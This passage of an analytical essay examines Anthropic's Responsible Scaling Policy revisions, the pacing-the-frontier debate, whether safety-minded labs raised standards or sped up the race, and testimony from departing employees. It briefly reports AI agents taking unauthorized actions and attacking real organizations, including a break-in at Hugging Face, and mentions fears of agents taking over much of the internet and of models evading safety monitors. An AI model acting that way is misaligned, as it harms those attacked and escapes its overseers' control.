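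The commitment to pause became weaker well before 2026. In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote extended the exception, which had covered a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, to any developer at the same threshold with weaker safeguards. Anthropic promised that in such a case it would also press the US government to regulate.

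Anthropic made the two changes of 2025 just before the old terms would have mattered, since it first applied ASL-3 safeguards that May. It had reasons for both. It thought capabilities did not fall naturally into levels, and it added a higher threshold for weapons development in the same version. It also thought large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one. These arguments are sensible, but the timing invites suspicion of motivated reasoning.

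The policy worked at the one threshold Anthropic reached. Anthropic (2026) said it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, though it was unsure whether its models were dangerous enough to need them. It said the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also said the burden had been reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what the company would have done if compliance had required a long pause.

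### What version 3.0 changed and kept

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said it had dropped its general commitment to pause because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and more responsible ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

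Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies were complete. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible".

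Some of the remaining commitments apply whatever rivals do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to prevent its models from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, and acknowledge in it when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

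Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- *If Anthropic is clearly ahead.* When it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *If all its competitors are careful.* When there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their precautions.
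- *If a competitor finds a better safeguard.* Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if the cost is no higher than it was for the competitor, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these terms requires a delay when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation founders usually describe when they explain why their own lab must compete. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unusual. In later versions, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases these terms do not cover, but it doesn't promise to.

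The term "highly capable" also sets a high bar. In AI research, version 3.4 requires either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic says a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not show. But AI could therefore be doing a very large share of the research before the company had any duty to wait.

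### Karnofsky's defense and his critics

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it partly by arguing that the policy was never meant to depend on unbreakable promises. He says a company could try safeguards voluntarily, others could copy them, and governments could then require them of everyone. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had included language about competitors. He accepts that many people still thought the company had committed to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

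He also thinks that strict commitments gave the company bad incentives. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force a pause or a very expensive response, the people judging the model had a reason to find that it had not. This is a good argument, and it relies on the same suspicion of motivated reasoning that critics have about the labs. But it supports having outsiders judge whether a model has crossed a threshold at least as well as it supports removing the penalty for crossing one.

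Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not meet its old standards: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception for rivals, or drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third, because using the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also valued the risk reports, which no other frontier company produced in the same form, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards.

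Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public commitment to pause would have damaged its reputation, whereas a report admitting to a high risk will attract much less attention. An actual pause would also have been strong evidence that the company took the danger seriously, and might have persuaded others to act. They fear that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. They add that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the problem is really one of collective action. They also wanted more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

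Other critics objected that a commitment its maker can cancel at any time is only a statement of present plans. Some said people had chosen jobs or careers partly because they believed the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. That is a fair point about private conversations, but Anthropic made the commitment in a published policy and in its statement to the British government.

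### Restraint in 2026

Six months after giving up the general commitment to pause, Anthropic paused some training. Its models had attacked real organizations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI was also pausing some of its work, and Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

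In September Amodei proposed a plan for pacing the frontier without halting AI development. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in this way.
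2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take without waiting for others, and by November, within about two months of the promise, it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This partly answers the complaint by Williams and Freund that Anthropic was assessing itself. But a company can let evaluators in without slowing down. Amodei wanted rivals to join in any slowdown, as did the 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

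On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down alone after all. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

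Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and it is half the lead of a lab that is three months ahead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of waiting periods. They explain that researchers can keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

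| Measure | Estimated delay by Lifland | Estimated delay to superintelligence by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

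The estimates for waiting periods assume that the waits apply throughout AI's rapid improvement, not just to one model. Gould and Bostock conclude that these measures would not gain the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

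These criticisms concern how much time the measures gain for everyone, which was not the main purpose of the November delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay may be worth far more than two or three days, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it is. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which quotes the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The embedded evaluators could answer this if Anthropic let them publish what they find.

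### How one belief supports both decisions

The own-lab belief gives founders a reason to promise restraint, because a public promise attracts careful recruits, reassures governments and gives rivals something to copy. It also gives them a reason to withdraw the promise when keeping it would mean losing the lab's position. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when another lab does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

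Anyone who accepted those numbers in September 2023 should have thought a commitment to pause unilaterally was a bad bet then too. Anthropic already had rivals and expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not Anthropic built it. Its best answer is that it had hoped governments would act before the hardest safeguards became necessary, but they did not. That hope was reasonable in 2023, but Anthropic did not make its commitment conditional on governments acting.

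The belief can justify both making a promise and withdrawing it, so neither is good evidence that a lab is safer than its rivals. Which promises last is more informative. So far Anthropic has kept those that let it stay in the race, such as the ASL-3 safeguards and the embedded evaluators, and has withdrawn the one that might have forced it to drop out. The best counterevidence is the November delay, because Anthropic gave up time in a close race without an accident forcing it to. But no lab has yet faced a clear choice between keeping a promise and staying at the frontier.

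Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely does not depend on competitors, but Anthropic itself decides whether that condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Outsiders could rely on the promise more if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop and let the evaluators now working inside the company judge whether that evidence had appeared.

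## Whether safety-minded entrants raised standards or sped up the race

Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful lab would make its rivals more careful, while critics feared it would speed them up. Both effects can occur together, and the break-even condition depends on the difference between them (*a* − *b*). The evidence is a few episodes in which a lab founded in the name of safety acted and its rivals then changed their behavior. Nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without that lab, so the strength of each episode as evidence depends on what else could explain the change.

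### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic counts its rivals' frameworks among its policy's successes and writes that both companies adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months. It adds that some companies have installed filters like its own against requests for help with biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks.

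The main alternative explanation is government pressure. The British government asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, sixteen companies promised at a second summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. This pressure explains why companies wrote frameworks, but not as well why OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose a design so close to Anthropic's, in which a company names dangerous abilities in advance and ties safeguards to them. Anthropic probably deserves more credit for the frameworks' design than for companies' decisions to write them.

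A loophole spread in much the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its framework that applies when rivals are careless. Google DeepMind added a similar one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Each lab may have decided independently that it was uncomfortable binding only itself. But if Anthropic deserves credit for the frameworks because its rivals soon followed, it also deserves blame for the loophole for the same reason.

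No study appears to have checked whether companies behaved differently after adopting a framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had frameworks when their agents attacked real organizations in 2026. The filters are better evidence of changed conduct, because outsiders can test them. Still, a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon has legal and reputational reasons to install filters, regardless of what Anthropic does.

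### Recruits, and rivals who endorsed pacing

Amodei supports his claim of a race to the top by saying that rivals take more interest in a responsible practice once recruits tell them it was their reason for choosing Anthropic. This is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. A rival that loses several of them for the same reason has a commercial motive to copy the practice, even if its leaders care little about safety. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

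But he names no practice, company or date, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz also doubts that candidates' praise reliably shows what they care about, because those who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise the practices it is proud of. A rival may therefore misjudge how much these practices matter to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good anyway. A misled rival that adopts a good practice becomes more careful, though it may drop the practice once it learns what recruits want.

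In the next episode, rivals seemed at first to follow Anthropic's lead. Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on September 12, 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed. Their support meant that the heads of three leading American AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

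Altman's words suggest that the essay did not change his mind. He wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, 2026). In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. He called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

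Lab employees were also pressing for change, and their July letter called for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development. Its signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. A frightening accident and pressure from employees therefore explain Altman's position at least as well as Anthropic's example does. Musk's support is even weaker evidence of higher standards, since xAI had received an F in that summer's AI Safety Index.

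### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI made a bigger competitive sacrifice when Pachocki (2026) published its models' pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first long stage of training, so lower is better. Labs guard these numbers because they show how fast each lab is improving. Pachocki admitted that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

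Pachocki proposed that labs agree on a threshold based on loss and other measurements that none would cross until researchers reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's disclosure is some of the best evidence that good practice spreads between labs. Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when he wrote about shared safety measures. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

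Government pressure may also have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman said the discussion could advance the goals of the White House accord, in which labs had agreed to establish safety standards.

OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to prefer this measure. AI models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that a naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer than OpenAI to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for.

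Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as responding "in kind". In this episode OpenAI led and Anthropic followed, which counts somewhat against the belief that rivals become more careful because Anthropic leads.

Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss because loss does not reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches skills such as solving problems and writing code. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1 and o3) had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index combining many ability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable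 o3.

Kaplan wants labs to track three other things: a model's abilities after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the labs would check the results. His objection is reasonable, but Anthropic also has an interest in which measure the labs choose. The exchange has made both labs more open about their progress but has not yet slowed either of them.

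### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

OpenAI's founders created the company because they did not trust Google to be careful with AI, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seven years later, in November 2022, made Google less careful. At the time, Google had done much of the research behind modern AI but had not put a chatbot into its main products. Employees said the company was wary of the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised, according to The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023).

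Google then declared a "code red". ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Google reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products. Shortly before launching its chatbot Bard in March 2023, Google asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar", and others said its advice on landing a plane would cause a crash and its advice on scuba diving could kill someone. Google launched Bard anyway, as Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) recounts.

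This episode is the clearest example of a safety-minded lab speeding up a rival, because memos and employees describe why Google hurried. But they can't show how long Google would otherwise have waited. Another company might have released a popular chatbot within a year, possibly Anthropic, which already had a chatbot.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. If it had released Claude that summer, the rush might have started a few months earlier, set off by Anthropic instead of OpenAI. By waiting, Anthropic may have missed the fame and customers that ChatGPT brought OpenAI, though a company that young may have lacked the staff and computing power to serve millions of people. It released Claude in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

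A defender of Anthropic can cite this as proof of the inevitability premise, because Anthropic waited and the race began without it. But OpenAI began the race, and its founders had also promised to be careful. Anthropic's founders had worked there until about two years earlier. If both labs had kept their chatbots private, Google's caution might have lasted longer.

By December 2025 the pressure had reversed, and Altman declared his own code red because of Google's latest model. Fortune (2025) named Anthropic and Meta among OpenAI's other rivals in an increasingly fierce race. Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Nothing in that report suggests that OpenAI cut its safety work, so it is evidence that the company hurried, but not that it was careless.

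### What a third strong lab added

There is less evidence that Anthropic itself sped up the race. Zarkesh believes it did so significantly by advancing the frontier, pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that improves itself, and helping Chinese developers. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, but gives no figures for either effect.

A new lab's money and staff are a poor measure of how much it speeds up the field. Skilled researchers and advanced chips are scarce in the short run, so Anthropic uses some that its rivals would otherwise have had, which slows those rivals a little. Anthropic speeds up the field only by attracting extra investment, coming up with new ideas, and releasing products that make competitors feel more urgency.

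If that urgency was strong, AI should have improved faster after Anthropic caught up with the leaders. The research group Epoch AI found that progress did speed up in 2024, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found a much sharper change in OpenAI's numbers in 2026.

| Measure | When progress sped up | By how much | What happened around then |
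|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests | April 2024 | 90% | Anthropic had released Claude 3 a month earlier; labs were turning to reinforcement learning |
| METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete | October 2024 | 40% | OpenAI had released its first reasoning model a month earlier |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About sevenfold (from 0.022 to 0.156 a year) | AI was doing a growing share of AI research |

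Epoch AI points to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, rather than to Claude 3, which someone looking only at the first row might blame. The scores in Faisal's article fit Epoch AI's explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, three points above GPT-4o, and its successor scored 133. OpenAI's o1 then reached 142.5, the biggest jump in that sequence. OpenAI may nevertheless have worked harder on reasoning because Anthropic had overtaken it.

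The 2026 change is hard to attribute to one lab, too. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that this was happening across the industry. The size of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text.

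The help Zarkesh has in mind is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers may have benefited from Anthropic this way, but they could have distilled OpenAI's or Google's models instead, so Anthropic's contribution is only the difference between Claude's answers and the best ones available elsewhere. Distillation also mainly helps followers catch up rather than advancing the frontier. That can still be dangerous, because a leader with a rival close behind has less room for caution.

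Even openness can speed up the race. Alongside the loss curve, Faisal reports, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. The disclosure helps regulators, who might otherwise rely on computing power to decide which models to watch. But competitors also learn from it that they can reach the frontier with less computing power than they thought.

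### Where Anthropic's founders would otherwise have worked

All these comparisons depend on what one assumes Anthropic's founders would have done if they had not started the company. They had led the training of GPT-3, so they would probably have sped up whichever lab employed them.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, that company would have been stronger and perhaps more careful. Much the same people would have done much the same work, so Anthropic's existence would then have added little technical progress. Its main effects would have come from splitting one lab into two competitors. If the founders had instead gone into independent safety research, as Paul Christiano did, the field would have lost most of their work on capabilities, so compared with that outcome, founding Anthropic sped up AI development a good deal.

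People often switch between these assumptions without noticing. A defender who says that Anthropic barely sped up the field, because its founders would have built the same models at OpenAI, cannot also give Anthropic full credit for its safety work, because the same people might have done much of it at OpenAI and persuaded OpenAI to write a framework. A critic who counts every Claude model as speeding up the field should also count all of Anthropic's safety research as an added benefit.

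### The cost of leading

Amodei concedes that a lab's influence and its effect on the race both grow as it moves toward the front. A lab therefore does not automatically do more good by being ahead.

In an invented example, a lab close behind the leaders has a 10% chance of building the decisive system. Its part in the race raises its rivals' risk by 2%, and its good influence lowers that risk by 4%. If the lab moves into the lead, its chance of building the system rises to 40%, but the race effect grows to 9% and the influence effect to 7%. By the break-even calculation, leading is then better than following only if the lab is more than 10% safer than its average rival (*k* below 0.9). Success at making rivals safer makes leading harder to justify, because it shrinks the lab's safety advantage.

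The record gives little support to the claim that a leader has much more influence. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, its models trailed GPT-4, yet OpenAI had a similar document within three months. By 2026 Anthropic was among the leaders, but GovAI's analysts found that no other frontier company produced risk reports in the same form. The comparison is imperfect, since a detailed risk report takes more work and reveals more than a policy does. Mowshowitz concludes that a lab can run a race to the top from second place or a shared lead.

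He also thinks the bargain is bad if even the leading company's safety standards are too low. He says Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". On that view, a rival that matches Anthropic on safety and also moves faster could end up more dangerous. Amodei could answer that rivals would have raced anyway, and that inadequate safeguards are better than none.

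### What evidence could settle the question

Records of rivals' decisions would be the best evidence that safety-minded entrants sped up the race. Google's memos show that it hurried because of ChatGPT. Similar documents from OpenAI and Google could show whether they launched products earlier, or cut testing short, because of Claude. Such documents may eventually become public, since lawsuits have already released many of the founders' emails.

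To test whether safety-minded entrants raised standards, researchers could list the practices Anthropic adopted before any government asked for them, then check how many its rivals copied and how soon. They could compare this with the spread of practices that began at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Evaluators working inside several labs could also check whether a company had ever delayed a release or added a safeguard because its safety framework required it.

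Even with all this evidence, researchers would need to compare the months of preparation lost with the reduction in risk. If each extra month of preparation lowered the risk by 1%, a lab that brought dangerous AI forward by six months would have to lower the risk from its rivals' AI by about 6% to compensate. At 3% per month, it would have to lower that risk by about 18%.

Amodei's case for pacing implies that time is now very valuable, which makes any speed his company adds today more harmful than it would have been earlier. If he is also right that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, any acceleration Anthropic caused in its early years may have done little harm, provided it shortened only the period when models were weak, but acceleration since then is harder to excuse.

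No one seems to have made a credible estimate of any single lab's net effect. The critic who guessed at Anthropic's net harm per dollar did not derive the figure from data. The AI Futures Project has estimated what a six-week delay achieves, but not how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because Anthropic exists. The strongest evidence of acceleration is about OpenAI's effect on Google. Evidence of raised standards consists, at its strongest, of documents and disclosures whose effect on safety nobody has measured. Neither is enough to calculate *a* − *b*, so a founder who is confident it is negative is relying mostly on judgment.

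## What employees say, from inside and after leaving

Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, such as how their lab weighs a safety concern against a rival's progress. But the people who work at a careful lab are not a random sample of informed observers, and neither are those who leave it.

### Who joins, stays and leaves

Most people who think a careful frontier lab increases the risk from AI don't apply to one. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers think such a lab lowers the risk, and that these believers are nine times as likely as the others to join it. About 79% of the lab's hires will then be believers. If half of the doubters and a tenth of the believers later leave, believers will make up 87% of the remaining staff, although nobody has changed their mind. Doubters will make up 56% of those who left. Current staff at this hypothetical lab would therefore be more confident in it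 than former staff, however safe it was.

Money and pride add to the effect. People who stay may own shares that gain value as the company grows, and people who leave have a decision to justify. Testimony from either group is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when the speaker has changed their mind about the lab.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not understood how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had understood but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

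Coxon, who had worked at both companies, was describing the own-lab belief. He objected that such a gamble requires extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and that a private company should not be the one to take it. He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

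Money doesn't explain what Coxon did. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a September interview for Axios, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could lose value in the slowdown he wanted. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore mainly about the decision to race and the safety compromises he expects a racing company to make in future. He also said he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead.

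Two Anthropic researchers who stayed supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10%. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he thought the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

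Some critics regard such warnings as advertising, or as a bid for regulation that would favor the largest companies. VandeHei and Allen disagree, because dozens of people inside the labs had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. Hubinger's admission would also be odd advertising for a company about to sell shares to the public. Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon about the danger, but neither added that Anthropic should leave the race. Stanciuc observes that Coxon and Hubinger accept much the same facts, but that only one of them found the argument about worse competitors a good enough reason to keep working.

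Anthropic did not immediately respond, so *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) quoted its recent statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development. He may or may not have meant it as a reply, but like Coxon, he hoped for agreements between labs.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

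Shaya Zarkesh knew Anthropic for much longer than Coxon did. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left around August 2026, partly because Zarkesh had lost confidence that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. That doubt grew during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. In November, Zarkesh published the letter to former colleagues.

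Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. The trouble grows out of that sincerity:

1. Staff believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good with advanced AI.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead then becomes an altruistic act, and it is easier to justify compromising on safety for the sake of staying at the frontier.
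3. If competitors turned out to be nearly as well-intentioned, Anthropic would have less reason to speed up AI development itself.
4. The company therefore has an incentive to go on thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI.
5. This distrust makes it harder to reach the agreements that could slow everyone down.

The break-even condition shows how much can depend on the fourth step. The invented lab puts its own risk at 10% and its average rival's at 20%, and it lowers the total risk only if its own risk is less than 0.7 times its rivals'. Its staff can therefore believe they are helping only while they put the rivals' risk above about 14%. If they learned it was 13%, they would have to conclude that their work did harm, although nothing about their own lab had changed.

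Zarkesh thinks the incentive also works on individuals. People whose identity rests on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, so thinking better of competitors makes them feel worse about themselves. This incentive doesn't involve greed, so an employee who gave away all their shares would still feel it, perhaps more strongly than a colleague who joined for the salary.

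As evidence, Zarkesh describes how hard it was to get Anthropic to accept any decision that might put it behind. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh also mentions that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause and reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not store customers' data.

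These changes fit the mechanism, but the growing number of rivals over the same years and the greater usefulness of stronger models for safety research could also explain them. Zarkesh's own case is better evidence. Zarkesh joined because of the belief, came to reject it, and reports not having seen the full extent of their own motivated reasoning until after leaving. Coxon's remark about paranoia and Marks's about less responsible competitors also support the mechanism, although all three worked at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 and may have influenced one another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until early 2026, wrote on leaving of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma had seen the same difficulty in private life and in wider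 society, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic specifically.

The best reply to Zarkesh is that the distrust may be deserved, since Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI from inside. People who quit also have an incentive to see their former company as harmful, because that makes leaving more comfortable. Zarkesh's doubts grew stronger after the departure, which could equally be the result of learning from outsiders or of justifying the choice to leave.

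Zarkesh gives Anthropic credit in the letter, which makes pure self-justification less likely. Zarkesh praises the company for publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making the public aware of AI's risks. The letter also counts the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety work as real sacrifices that Anthropic made alone. Zarkesh doesn't call for the company to close, and thinks it could now do a great deal of good and no longer has to justify its existence by a low opinion of its competitors.

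Zarkesh also predicted in the letter that Anthropic would struggle to support any method of pacing that hurt its competitive position. The fear was that, because there are reasonable objections to every method, even Anthropic might be unable to separate those objections from its own interests. Eight days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, which was more cooperative than the letter might lead one to expect. He also objected to using loss as the limit, which fits Zarkesh's prediction. But Zarkesh had also called loss "a very rough indicator" of harm, so the objection alone doesn't show bias. A better test would be whether Anthropic ever accepts a method that it thinks favors OpenAI.

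### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025, before starting at Anthropic, Carlsmith published his reasons for taking the job. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, and would now help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He thought the work was important and suited to his background as a philosopher, and he wanted direct experience of companies he had long written about.

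Carlsmith himself raises the objection to this work that most of the danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help with those. He answers that an obedient system could also do catastrophic harm if its instructions were flawed, and that the line between obeying and disobeying may not be clear.

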